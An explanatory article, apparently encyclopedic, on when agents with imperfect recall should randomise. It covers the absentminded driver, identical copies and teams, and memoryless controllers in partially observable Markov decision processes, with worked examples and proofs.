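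Each inequality compares what a driver gives up with what he gets when he departs from his usual choice. If a driver who almost always exits does continue at the first exit, he will almost certainly leave at the second. He then exchanges e₁ for e₂, and gains if e₂ > e₁. If a driver who almost always continues does leave the highway, he is about equally likely to do so at either exit. He then exchanges m for the average of e₁ and e₂, and gains if that average is greater than m.

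Together the inequalities also imply that e₂ > m, since 2m is less than e₁ + e₂, which is less than 2e₂. The best probability of continuing is the one at which the slope is zero:

p = (e₂ − e₁) / (2(e₂ − m)).

For the original driver, e₁ = 0, e₂ = 4 and m = 1. The second exit is better than the first, and 2m = 2 is less than e₁ + e₂ = 4, so he should randomise. The formula gives p = 4/(2 × 3) = ⅔, as before.

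Now suppose that home is worth only 1.5 to him. It is still the best outcome, and he still cannot reach it with a fixed rule. But 2m = 2 is now more than e₁ + e₂ = 1.5, so the second inequality fails. His expected payoff, 1.5p − 0.5p², rises until p = 1, so he should plan for the motel. The formula for p would give 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. Frąckiewicz states that, in general, randomising is better only if home is worth more than 2, twice the value of the motel. Below that value, the chance of getting home does not make up for the risk of leaving too early.

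The driver should also stop randomising if the first exit is bad enough. With payoffs of 4 for home and 1 for the motel, the second inequality fails once the disastrous area has a payoff of −2 or less, and he should then always continue.

| First exit | Second exit | Motel | Best probability of continuing | Expected payoff | Best payoff with a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.667 | 1.33 | 1 |
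| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 0.495 | 26.25 | 2 |

In the third row, the driver lives at the first exit. The first inequality fails, and he gets home every time by always exiting. His absentmindedness does him no harm, because he never needs to take two different actions.

The fourth row is a variation that Schwarz discusses, with a second motel at the first exit. Always exiting and always continuing both have a payoff of 1, so a driver who compares only fixed rules would be indifferent. Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives him 1.75 on average.

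The last row comes from *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham for their game theory course. Their example has two players, but the second has a move that is never worse than the alternative. Once that move is fixed, the first player faces the driver's problem with payoffs of 2, 100 and 1. Jackson and colleagues observe that the payoff of 100 is irrelevant under mixed strategies, because a player who picks one action in advance and repeats it can never reach it. If the player makes a fresh draw each time, the best probability of continuing is 98/198, or about 0.495, which gives an expected payoff of about 26.

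In that example the best plan is close to a fair coin toss because one outcome is worth so much more than the others. The same happens to the original driver as home becomes more valuable. If home is worth just over 2, he should exit very rarely. If it is worth 4, he should exit a third of the time. As its value rises further, his best probability of exiting approaches one half, the probability that gives him the best chance of getting home.

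### When the agent has a second information set

An absentminded agent may also have other information sets, and what it does there can determine whether it should randomise, as Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 4 shows. The agent chooses L or R at an information set that it may visit twice. If it chooses R on the first visit, it gets 0. If it chooses L, it returns to the same information set and chooses again. It then makes a final choice between L and R at another information set, which it visits at most once. It gets 1 for choosing L all three times, 3 for choosing L, then R, then R, and 0 otherwise.

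Let a be the probability of L at the information set that the agent may visit twice, and b the probability of L at the other. Then

expected payoff = a²b + 3a(1 − a)(1 − b).

The agent does best with a pure strategy here, even though it can reach the highest payoff in the tree, 3, only by randomising, since it has to take L on one visit and R on the next. The formula is a weighted average of a² and 3a(1 − a), with weights b and 1 − b. The first term is at most 1, when a = 1, and the second is at most ¾, when a = ½. Their weighted average therefore cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if a = b = 1. So the agent should always choose L, for a payoff of 1.

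The agent doesn't benefit from randomising because a fair coin gives it only a 1 in 4 chance of taking L and then R. With a payoff of 3, that chance is worth ¾, less than the 1 it can get for certain. If the payoff were more than 4 instead of 3, the agent should randomise at the first information set and always choose R at the second.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, use a similar tree in which randomising does pay. Their agent has three actions, L, C and R, at an information set that it may visit twice, and two actions, X and Y, at another. If l, r, x and y are the probabilities of L, R, X and Y, the expected payoff is

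5lrx + ry.

A pure strategy gets nothing from the first term, because one of l and r must be 0. The best pure strategy, R and Y, has a payoff of 1. If the agent chooses between L and R with a fair coin and always chooses X, its expected payoff is 5 × ¼ = 1.25. This is the most it can get, since lr is at most ¼ and the formula is linear in x.

In both examples, the agent has to choose between a certain payoff of 1 and a 1 in 4 chance of a larger prize. The gamble is worthwhile if the prize is 5 but not if it is 3.

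### More than two visits

Each further visit to an information set can add another factor of the same probability to the expected payoff. Tewolde and colleagues note that the expected payoff is always a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities. Each term multiplies together at most as many of these probabilities as there are decisions on the path with the most decisions. If a path visits one information set three times, the expected payoff can therefore include the cube of a probability.

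Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give an example with three visits. The agent gets 1 if it continues all three times and 10 if it continues twice and then exits. If it exits earlier, it gets 0. With c as the probability of continuing,

expected payoff = c³ + 10c²(1 − c) = 10c² − 9c³.

Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. The expected payoff peaks at about 1.83, when c = 20/27, or about 0.74. The agent continues more often than the original driver because it has to pass two exits instead of one before it leaves.

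With three visits, the agent can no longer tell from the slopes at the two ends of the curve whether it should randomise. Suppose that the first exit in this example has a payoff of 1 instead of 0, so that the expected payoff becomes (1 − c) + 10c²(1 − c) + c³. Always exiting and always continuing now both give 1. If an agent that always exits started continuing 1 time in 20, its expected payoff would fall to about 0.97, because whenever it passed the first exit it would usually leave at the second, which has a payoff of 0. But if it continues 7 times in 10, its expected payoff is about 2.1. An agent that considered only small changes to its plan of always exiting would miss this, so it has to examine the whole curve.

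## Why do identical copies or team members need to randomise?

Several agents can face the absentminded driver's problem even if none of them forgets anything. If ten copies of a program must choose at the same moment and follow the same fixed rule, they all do the same thing. When the best outcome requires them to do different things, they can reach it only if each copy randomises independently.

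### An organisation as a single agent

Isbell's decision maker is an organisation whose members share the same interests. As Piccione and Rubinstein explain, its instructions to them form a strategy, with one instruction for each information set. The organisation can have imperfect recall even if no member forgets anything. For example, a firm whose night clerk does not know what the day clerk did is in the same position as a person who has forgotten what he did that afternoon.

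Whether a team needs to randomise depends on whether its members share an instruction. When Alice and Bob played heads or tails as a team, each had their own information set, so the team could give them different instructions and gained nothing from tossing coins. A team that can issue only one instruction for everybody may gain from randomising.

A decision tree can represent n copies acting at once by having them move one after another, in any order. The order does not affect the outcome, because no copy sees what the others have done. If all the copies have the same information and follow the same rule, their decision points form one information set, and every course of play passes through it n times. The tree is then the same as that of one absentminded agent making the same decision n times. Conversely, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local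 Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, note that a one-player game with imperfect recall can be read as a game in which several players use the same strategy.

A behavioural strategy here means that each copy makes its own independent random draw. Software copies do not do this automatically. If they all run the same pseudo-random number generator from the same starting value, they all get the same result, which is equivalent to making a single draw in advance and gains nothing.

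Emmons and colleagues give the example of two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. Each taxi picks a group without knowing which one the other has picked, and the payoff is the number of groups that get a ride. If both taxis follow the same fixed rule, they go to the same group and the payoff is 1. If each takes the work trip with probability p, they split up with probability 2p(1 − p), so

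expected payoff = 1 + 2p(1 − p).

This is highest at p = ½, where it is 1.5. Two taxis with different instructions would get 2.

### Ten copies and ten sites

The taxis are a small case of a more general problem. Suppose that n copies each choose one of m sites, and the payoff is the number of different sites they visit. Let p₁, …, pₘ be the probabilities that the common rule gives to the sites. Each copy misses site 1 with probability 1 − p₁, so all n copies miss it with probability (1 − p₁)ⁿ. Adding up the chances that at least one copy visits each site gives

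expected payoff = [1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ] + … + [1 − (1 − pₘ)ⁿ].

A pure strategy sends every copy to the same site, for a payoff of 1. If n copies each choose uniformly at random among m sites, the expected payoff is m(1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ). For ten copies and ten sites, this is 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5.

| Copies choosing among ten sites | Same fixed rule | Uniform random choice | A different site for each copy, as far as possible |
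|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 40 | 1 | 9.9 | 10 |

If ten copies each choose one of ten sites at random, the chance that they all choose different sites is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,756. On average they miss three or four sites.

Uniform choice is nevertheless the best common rule, because each site has diminishing returns. The chance of a visit to site 1 rises with its probability p₁ at the rate n(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻¹. This rate falls as p₁ grows (the chance is concave in p₁), because sending a copy to a site helps only if the other n − 1 copies all miss it. With ten copies, the rate is about 3.9 when p₁ = 0.1 but only 1.3 when p₁ = 0.2. Moving a little probability from a more likely site to a less likely one therefore raises the expected payoff, so no unequal set of probabilities can be best. Ten copies that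 chose uniformly among only five of the sites would visit about 4.5 on average.

Now suppose that the copies are numbered 1 to 10 and can read their own numbers. If all are instructed to "go to the site with your number", they will cover all ten sites, which random choices would not guarantee. The single information set has split into ten, one for each copy, and each course of play passes through each set once. The team is therefore no longer absentminded, so by Isbell's result it cannot gain from randomising, whatever the payoffs.

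### Unequal sites and longer searches

In *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, Collet and Korman (2018) study the same problem with sites of different value. Their motivating example is a group of animals spreading over patches of food. The total payoff is the combined value of the sites that at least one animal visits.

Take two copies and two sites, worth 1 and ½. A copy's visit adds the value of a site only if the other copy is somewhere else. Under the best common rule, what a visit adds must therefore be the same at both sites, or the copies should shift some probability to the site where it adds more. If q is the probability of going to the better site, then

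1 × (1 − q) = ½ × q,

so q = ⅔. The expected payoff is 1 × (1 − 1/9) + ½ × (1 − 4/9), or about 1.17. A fixed rule gets 1, and different instructions get 1.5. A visit to either site adds ⅓ on average, so if there were a third site worth only 0.1, the copies should never go there.

Collet and Korman show that each of n copies should visit a site of value f with probability 1 − α/f^(1/(n−1)), where the constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1, and should never visit sites below a certain value. They also prove that this is the only optimal common rule, and that it always collects more than 63% of what the copies could collect with different instructions. The 63% bound holds because the best common rule does at least as well as choosing uniformly among the n most valuable sites. Under that uniform rule, each of these sites has probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of getting at least one visit, which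 is always greater than 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

Collet and Korman prove that selfish players choose the same probabilities in equilibrium if a player who is alone at a site gets the site's full value and players who meet there get nothing. Each player's expected reward at a site then equals what its visit is expected to add to the total. If players who met shared the value equally, both players in the example would go to the better site, since half its value is as much as the other site's full value.

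Copies may also search for many steps, each remembering its own actions but not knowing the others'. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, consider searchers that open boxes to find a treasure and differ only in their random choices. If the treasure is equally likely to be in any box, each searcher should keep picking at random from the boxes it has not yet opened. With many searchers, this takes about twice as long as a fully coordinated search. Ten searchers with 1,000 boxes need about 91 steps on average, compared with about 50 if they divided the boxes among themselves and about 500 if they all opened the boxes in the same fixed order.

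### Teams that need an exact pattern

Randomising works fairly well in these problems because the team gets credit for partial success. It does much worse when the team must produce one exact pattern.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) give an example of this in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which discusses the practice of training cooperating agents to share a single policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In their example, an even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team gets 1 if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and 0 otherwise. If every agent chooses 1 with probability q, the expected payoff is 2qⁿᐟ²(1 − q)ⁿᐟ². This is highest at q = ½, where it is 2/2ⁿ.

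Two agents tossing fair coins therefore succeed half the time, but ten succeed only once in 512 attempts. Randomising still does better than any fixed rule they all share, which always fails, but worse than giving each agent separate instructions, which always succeeds. Ten agents succeed so rarely largely because particular agents must match. If any even split counted, they would succeed about a quarter of the time, because 252 of the 1,024 possible results are even splits.

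In the XOR game, two agents have to choose different numbers. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that agents sharing a policy cannot learn to play it optimally, whereas agents with separate policies can. The proof also covers random policies, since even agents that each flip a fair coin win only half the time.

Sometimes identical team members should not try to take different actions. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose action a, b or c. They get 1 if they all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. If the robots tried for the larger prize, their best strategy would be for each to choose b with probability 0.1 and c with probability 0.9. Exactly one would then choose b about 39% of the time. The prize would have to be worth more than about 2.6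 for this to beat a certain 1, so the robots should all choose a.

The team may also need only a few different instructions. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, with a group of guests at each corner. Each butler holds either food or drink, and guests can reach the butlers at their own corner and the two neighbouring ones. A group adds 2 to the payoff if it can get both food and drink, 1 if it can get only drink, and 0 if it cannot get drink. If all the butlers must follow the same fixed rule, they do best by holding drink, for a total of 4. If each butler instead independently holds food with probability √2 − 1, or about 0.41, the expected total is about 6.6. But if one pair of opposite butlers can be told to hold food and the other pair to hold drink, every group can get both, and the total is 8 without any randomising.

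Emmons and colleagues tested how often the best common rule is random by generating team games with two to five interchangeable players and two to five actions. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best common rule they found involved randomising in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game. The best rule they found never involved randomising when the highest payoffs went to teams whose members all chose the same action. They made 20 attempts to solve each game, so they may have missed a better rule in some of them.

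### Can one member do better alone?

Suppose a team randomises using a common rule that is locally optimal, meaning that no small change all the members make together raises the expected payoff. The main theorem of Emmons and colleagues shows that no single member can then raise the expected payoff by departing from the rule, however large the departure, so the rule is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem applies to teams whose members all receive the same payoff and, in the simplest case, are interchangeable.

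The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one member could raise the expected payoff by an amount d by switching to some action. Now suppose each of the n members switches to that action with a small probability ε. The probability that exactly one member switches is about nε, and the average gain in that case is d. The probability that two or more switch is proportional to ε², so any harm from this becomes negligible compared with the gain as ε shrinks. A small change to the common rule would therefore raise the payoff, which contradicts the assumption that the rule was locally optimal.

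For example, when the ten copies choose uniformly among the ten sites, any nine of them all miss a given site with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The tenth copy therefore adds about 0.39 to the expected payoff wherever it goes, so the expected payoff would stay the same if it alone always went to site 1. If all ten copies always went to site 1, the payoff would drop from about 6.5 to 1.

An equilibrium need not be a good common rule, however. Suppose each group of taxi passengers is large enough to need both taxis, and the payoff is 1 if the taxis go to the same group and 0 if they split up. If one taxi tosses a fair coin, the expected payoff is ½ whatever the other does, so it is an equilibrium for both to toss coins. But this is the worst common rule, and the taxis would get 1 if both always went to the first group or both always went to the second.

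Two members acting together can often improve on a random rule even when one member cannot. If one of the ten copies always goes to site 1 and another always goes to site 2, they avoid colliding with each other, and the expected payoff rises from 6.51 to 6.56. Emmons and colleagues prove that some small coordinated departure always improves a locally optimal common rule that randomises, except in degenerate cases involving certain ties in payoffs. No such departure improves a deterministic locally optimal rule. A developer who has trained a group of agents to a locally optimal shared policy therefore cannot improve the result by retraining just one agent, but may be able to by retraining two.

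The theorem also applies when the members have different roles, as long as the common rule is fixed before they learn their roles and each member is equally likely to have any role. The rule can then specify what to do in each role.

### Software on many devices and searches that must forget

In their 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a company whose recommendation software runs on many people's phones. The phones are not in constant contact with the company, so each has to choose a day's recommendations by itself. The company wants to find out which content people like. Under a pure strategy, every phone shows the same content and the company learns very little, so it is better for each phone to choose at random.

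The phones choose among types of content as the copies choose among sites. If there are ten types and the aim is to try as many as possible, 40 phones choosing uniformly at random will try 9.9 of them on average. Because randomising helps here, Tewolde and colleagues conclude that perfect recall cannot describe the situation. More specifically, the software has to be absentminded, because if each phone had its own information set, the company could assign the content in advance.

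Tewolde and colleagues suggest that it can be useful to treat programs with the same source code as a single agent, even when different people use them for different purposes. Researchers have also modelled an AI system as absentminded when it cannot tell tests from deployment.

Privacy rules may also require an agent to forget. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) consider a medical AI system that looks for suitable blood donors. People may be unwilling to disclose their HIV status or medical history unless the system deletes what it learns about anyone it finds unsuitable. If it also forgets that it examined them, it may examine them again.

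Suppose that exactly one of ten candidates is a suitable donor, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that the system can examine one candidate a day for ten days. It cannot tell what day it is and forgets every unsuitable candidate it examines, so it is in the same information set every day until it succeeds. With a fixed rule, it examines the same person every day and has a 1 in 10 chance of finding the donor. If it chooses uniformly at random each day, its chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A system that remembered whom it had examined would be certain to succeed. The forgetful system's problem is equivalent to that of ten copies choosing among ten sites, and its chance of finding the donor equals the expected share of sites the copies visit.

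Tewolde and colleagues turn this kind of search into a set of test problems for algorithms. Their agent sees a network of candidates, in which the suitable ones form connected groups, and tries to find as many suitable candidates as possible in a limited number of rounds. It remembers the suitable candidates it has found but forgets that it selected the others. On a grid, this resembles the game Battleship, played by someone who remembers every hit and forgets every miss. A hit changes the player's information set and suggests that the neighbouring squares are worth trying. After a miss, the player is back in the same information set, so a player following a fixed rule would fire at the same empty square again.

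## When should a controller that sees only its current observation act at random?

A controller that reacts only to its current observation may need to act at random if several hidden states can produce that observation and it can recur during a run. This is true of the Battleship player who forgets every miss, and of a simple robot that steers only by its current sensor readings. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn to act from rewards, wrote about such controllers before Piccione and Rubinstein published the driver's story. They have since worked out how much randomness a controller can need.

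### States, observations and policies

A Markov decision process models an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing world. At each step the world is in one of finitely many states, and the agent sees which one. The agent then chooses an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to its next state. The reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action.

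The agent may aim to maximise either its long-run average reward per step or its total discounted reward. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 1 in 10 chance that the run ends after each step.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, works in the same way, except that the agent sees only a signal of the state, called an observation. For example, a robot in an office block may see the same stretch of carpet and doors on every floor. A memoryless policy chooses an action, or action probabilities, from the current observation alone, using the same rule at every step.

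A run of a POMDP is a path through a decision tree, which may be infinite. For a memoryless controller, each observation is an information set and the policy is a behavioural strategy. The controller is absentminded if an observation can occur twice in one run.

Designers often limit a controller to its current observation to save memory and computation. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that memoryless policies may do worse than policies with memory but need far fewer parameters, which matters for a robot that carries its own computer. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done has perfect recall, so it need not randomise even if it cannot see the state.

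### A controller that sees the state

Every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic, so an agent cannot do better by randomising or by using the whole history of the run. Each time the agent returns to a state, it faces the same prospects as before, so the action that was best on the first visit is still best on later visits.

An argument known as policy improvement shows why the agent does not need to randomise. Suppose a memoryless policy randomises in some state s. Each action has an expected total reward if the agent takes it now and follows the old policy afterwards. The old policy's value at s is a weighted average of these totals, so at least one action, a, does at least as well as the average. Taking a on the next visit to s and then returning to the old policy therefore loses nothing, and the same is true of taking a on the next two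 visits, or any finite number. Because discounting makes distant visits matter less and less, taking a on every visit loses nothing either. The agent can repeat this for each state until no randomness is left.

The argument fails if the agent cannot tell s from another state. An action that is better than average in one state may be worse than average in the other, and the controller cannot adopt it in only one of them.

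### Two states that look alike

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proposed that programs unable to see the state should search among random policies as well as deterministic ones. They give an example with two states that look alike and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A earns R and moves the controller to the second state, while B loses R and leaves it where it is. In the second state, the effects of A and B are swapped, so B earns R and moves the controller back to the first.

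After the first step, the action that earns R is always the one the controller did not take last time. Earning R moves the controller to the state where the other action earns R, while losing R leaves it in the same state, where it still needs the other action. A fixed rule repeats the same action, so it loses R at every step after the first.

Suppose the controller instead chooses A with probability p at every step. Two successive actions differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so after the first step

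expected reward per step = R × 2p(1 − p) − R × (1 − 2p(1 − p)) = −R(2p − 1)².

The controller's expected reward is highest at p = ½, where it is zero. A controller that could see the state would receive R at every step, and one that remembered its last action could do nearly as well by alternating actions.

Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no limit to how far the best random policy can outperform the best deterministic one, or to how far it can fall short of the best policy for a controller that sees the state. Both gaps grow simply because the reward size R grows, so these results concern absolute differences, not proportions.

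### A corridor with a reversed cell

A standard textbook example has three cells in a row that all look the same to the controller, with a goal just beyond the right end. The controller starts in the left cell, and each step gives a reward of −1. In the two end cells, the actions "right" and "left" move the controller in the direction named, except that a wall blocks "left" in the left cell. In the middle cell, "right" moves it left and "left" moves it right.

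A controller that could see its position would choose right, left, right and arrive in three steps. A controller that cannot see its position never arrives by following a fixed rule. If it always chooses "right", it shuttles between the left and middle cells, and if it always chooses "left", it stays against the wall.

Let p be the probability of choosing "right", and let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the average number of steps to the goal from the left, middle and right cells. Each step costs 1 and then leaves the controller in a new cell or the same one, so

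T₁ = 1 + pT₂ + (1 − p)T₁

T₂ = 1 + pT₁ + (1 − p)T₃

T₃ = 1 + (1 − p)T₂.

The first equation simplifies to T₁ = T₂ + 1/p. Putting this and the third equation into the second gives T₂ = (3 − p)/(p(1 − p)), and therefore

T₁ = (4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p)).

The value of the policy from the left cell is −T₁. As p approaches 0 or 1, the denominator approaches zero and the average number of steps grows without limit. The average is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when p² − 4p + 2 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59, and the controller then takes 6 + 4√2 steps on average, or about 11.7.

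Tossing a fair coin is almost as good, at 12 steps. Nearly deterministic policies are much worse. Choosing "right" 95% of the time takes 44 steps, and choosing "left" 95% of the time takes 82. Many learning programs end up with such policies because they take the action with the higher estimated value, except on perhaps one step in ten, when they choose at random to keep exploring. A program like this can favour "right" or "left", but it cannot settle on a probability of 0.59.

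The best probability of choosing "right" also depends on where runs start. It is 3 − √6, or about 0.55, for runs that start in the middle cell, which then take 9.9 steps on average. A controller that starts in the right cell should always choose "right", which reaches the goal in one step. If it chooses "right" only 99% of the time, it takes about three steps on average, because when it moves back to the middle it needs about 200 more steps to reach the goal.

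A fully observed process has a single policy that is best from every state, but Singh and colleagues show with another small example that a POMDP may have no memoryless policy that is best for every observation at once. In it, the controller has only one choice to make, and raising the probability of one action raises the value of one observation and lowers that of another. Defining the best policy therefore requires either specifying how runs start or using the long-run average reward. Montúfar and colleagues mostly use the average. They assume that each policy leads to a single long-run pattern of states, so the average does not depend on where a run starts.

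### Which cells look alike

Whether the controller in the corridor should randomise depends on which cells it confuses. If it can recognise a cell, it always takes the action there that leads towards the goal.

| Cell the controller can recognise | Cells that look alike | Best probability of "right" in those cells | Average steps from the left cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 0.59 | 11.7 |
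| Left | Middle and right | 0.50 | 9 |
| Right | Left and middle | 0.41 | 6.8 |
| Middle | Left and right | 1 | 3 |
| All | None | – | 3 |

If the controller recognises only the middle cell, it still cannot tell the two ends apart, and it sees the same observation twice on its way to the goal. It does not need to randomise, because "right" is the correct action at both ends.

Randomising may also be useless when the hidden states call for different actions. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe a controller that is equally likely to be in either of two worlds and never sees which. It can stay put for a reward of 0 or make one of two kinds of switch. The first kind earns 1 in one world and loses 2 in the other, and the second kind has these rewards swapped. Either switch has an expected reward of −½, and so does any mixture of the two. The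 best memoryless policy is always to stay, although staying is not the best action in either world. Here the controller's actions do not affect what it can earn later, so its expected reward is linear in its action probabilities, however many times it acts.

A random policy can beat a bad fixed rule without being the best policy. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, switching earns 1 in a likely world and loses c in an unlikely one. If the unlikely world has a probability of 1% and c is 199, always switching is optimal in 99% of cases but has an expected reward of −1 per step. Tossing a coin between switching and staying halves the expected loss, while always staying avoids it.

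### Seeing the same thing again

A controller has no reason to randomise just because two states look alike if it meets their shared observation at most once in a run. If no observation recurs within a run, the run has at most as many steps as there are observations. The decision tree is then finite and free of absentmindedness, so by Isbell's result some deterministic memoryless policy does as well as any random one.

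Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which the amount of repetition can vary. A program is given a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. The run ends when the guess is correct. Each wrong guess adds a penalty of 1, after which the program gets the same picture again. The program was trained on other pictures, so it has only a probability for each label.

Suppose that it gives a probability of 0.9 to "shirt" and 0.1 to "coat", and let x be its probability of guessing "shirt" each time. If the picture shows a shirt, the program needs 1/x guesses on average, and all but the last are wrong. Therefore

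expected number of wrong guesses = 0.9/x + 0.1/(1 − x) − 1.

If the program always guesses "shirt", it has a 1 in 10 chance of going on forever. It does best by guessing "shirt" with probability ¾, which gives 0.6 wrong guesses on average. Ghosh and colleagues show that, in general, the program should guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. Here √0.9 is three times √0.1, so the program should guess "shirt" three times as often as "coat". Guessing "shirt" 90% of the time, in line with the odds, gives one wrong guess on average, the same as tossing a fair coin.

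If only the first guess counts, the probability of a wrong guess is 0.9(1 − x) + 0.1x. This falls in a straight line as x rises, so the program should always guess "shirt".

Now suppose that after a wrong guess the run continues with probability γ. A program that always guesses "shirt" can check whether to randomise by considering a small probability ε of guessing "coat" instead. If the picture shows a shirt, this costs it ε on average. If it shows a coat, the program would otherwise make 1/(1 − γ) wrong guesses. Each of those guesses now has a chance ε of being right, which would save the program 1/(1 − γ) in present and later losses. The total saving is about ε/(1 − γ)². So randomising pays if

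0.1/(1 − γ)² > 0.9,

which means that γ must be greater than ⅔. With less repetition than that, the likelier label is worth guessing every time, even though the program may see the same picture again.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this in 2021 with DQN, a standard learning algorithm that takes the action with the highest estimated value. They trained it on 10,000 pictures of clothing, then gave it new ones and allowed up to 20 guesses per picture. When its first guess was wrong, DQN repeated that guess until the run ended. A version that switched to random guessing after one mistake did better on the new pictures, as did a version that tried the labels in order of likelihood. All three did equally well on the training pictures. But both improved versions use some memory, since even the first must keep track of whether it has already guessed.

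### How much randomness can a controller need?

A controller never needs to randomise at an observation that only one state can produce. Müller and Montúfar (2021) prove this in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* for any POMDP with finitely many states, observations and actions, any starting distribution and any discount factor between 0 and 1. They show that for every memoryless policy, there is a memoryless policy that is deterministic at all such observations and has at least as high an expected discounted reward.

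Their proof starts from the form of the expected reward, which is always one polynomial in the action probabilities divided by another. If the controller changes its probabilities at only one observation, and k states can produce that observation, then both polynomials have degree at most k. For k = 1, let x measure how far the controller has moved from one choice of probabilities towards another. The expected reward is then

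(a + bx) / (c + dx),

where a, b, c and d do not depend on x. The slope of this function is (bc − ad)/(c + dx)², and the denominator is never negative, so the slope never changes sign. The reward is therefore highest at one end of the range. The same holds for more than two actions, and some single action is always at least as good as any mixture.

The corridor shows the difference between k = 1 and larger values. Suppose the controller recognises the left cell and chooses "right" there with probability q. With its other probabilities fixed, its average number of steps is a + b/q, where a and b are constants and b > 0, so it should set q = 1. In the two cells that still look alike, the formula is 1 + 2/(p(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = ½.

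Montúfar and Rauh proved in 2017, as Müller and Montúfar report, that every POMDP has an optimal memoryless policy that uses at most k actions at any observation that k states can produce. For example, if only two states can produce an observation, the controller needs at most two actions there, even if it has a hundred to choose from.

For k = 2, we can show this on a graph by plotting each action as a point. Its horizontal position is the expected total reward from taking that action in the first state and following the current policy afterwards, and its vertical position is the same total for the second state. A random choice among the actions is a weighted average of these points, so it lies in the polygon that encloses them. Moving that average right until it reaches the edge of the polygon gives a point that is just as good for the second state and at least as good for the first. Because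 the new point lies on an edge, it is a mixture of at most two actions. By the policy improvement argument, the controller loses nothing by using this mixture on every visit.

With three states the polygon becomes a solid, and each point on its surface is a mixture of at most three actions. With one state the points all lie on a line, and the best point is a single action. This again gives Müller and Montúfar's result, and also the result for fully observed processes, where each observation comes from only one state.

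Montúfar and colleagues had earlier bounded the total amount of randomness needed. Let O be the number of observations, U the number of those that more than one state can produce, and A the number of actions. They proved that some optimal memoryless policy gives positive probability to at most O + U(A − 1) pairs of an observation and an action. A deterministic policy gives positive probability to O such pairs. The result holds for both average and discounted rewards, and the bound does not depend on what the rewards are.

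The proof for average rewards is geometric. The average reward is linear in the shares of time that the controller spends in each state taking each action. If the controller sees the state, the possible shares form a solid with flat sides, so the average reward is highest at a corner, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. If some states look alike, the controller must use the same action probabilities in all of them, which makes the set of possible shares curved. But once its probabilities at the ambiguous observations are fixed, the remaining possible shares again form a solid with flat sides. The average reward is then highest at a corner of that solid, where the policy is deterministic at every other observation.

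These results are upper limits, and the table for the corridor includes a case in which two states look alike but one action is enough. In other cases the controller needs as many actions as there are states. Montúfar and colleagues give an example with n states that all look alike and n actions, with a different action correct in each state. The correct action earns 1 and moves the controller to a random state, while any other action loses 1 and leaves the state unchanged. A fixed rule eventually gets stuck in a state where its action is wrong, and then loses 1 on every step. A random policy that leaves out even one action also gets stuck, in the state that requires that action. The best memoryless policy chooses uniformly among all n actions. With ten states, it is right on one step in ten on average, for an average reward of −0.8.

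### Putting the randomness in the right place

Knowing where randomness is needed can make a policy easier to learn. In 2015 Montúfar and colleagues tested this idea in a small maze with four actions and ten observations, two of them ambiguous. Three cells send the controller back to the start, but only one of them gives a reward. Two other cells look alike. A controller that always moves in the same direction from both of them loops forever without reaching the reward, so it has to choose between east and west at random.

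An unrestricted memoryless policy for this maze has 30 free probabilities, three for each observation. By the theorem, some optimal policy needs at most six. Montúfar and colleagues trained five families of policies, with 2, 11, 23, 29 and 30 parameters. The smallest family did very badly because its action probabilities were the same for every observation. The family with 23 parameters did best, and they think this is because it was the simplest that could represent a nearly optimal policy. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one maze and five repetitions, and 23 parameters is far more than the theorem requires.

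Randomising only where it helps works better than randomising everywhere. In the corridor, a controller that recognises the left cell takes 9 steps on average if it tosses a fair coin only in the other two cells. If it also tosses a coin in the left cell, it takes 12, as it would if it recognised none of the cells.

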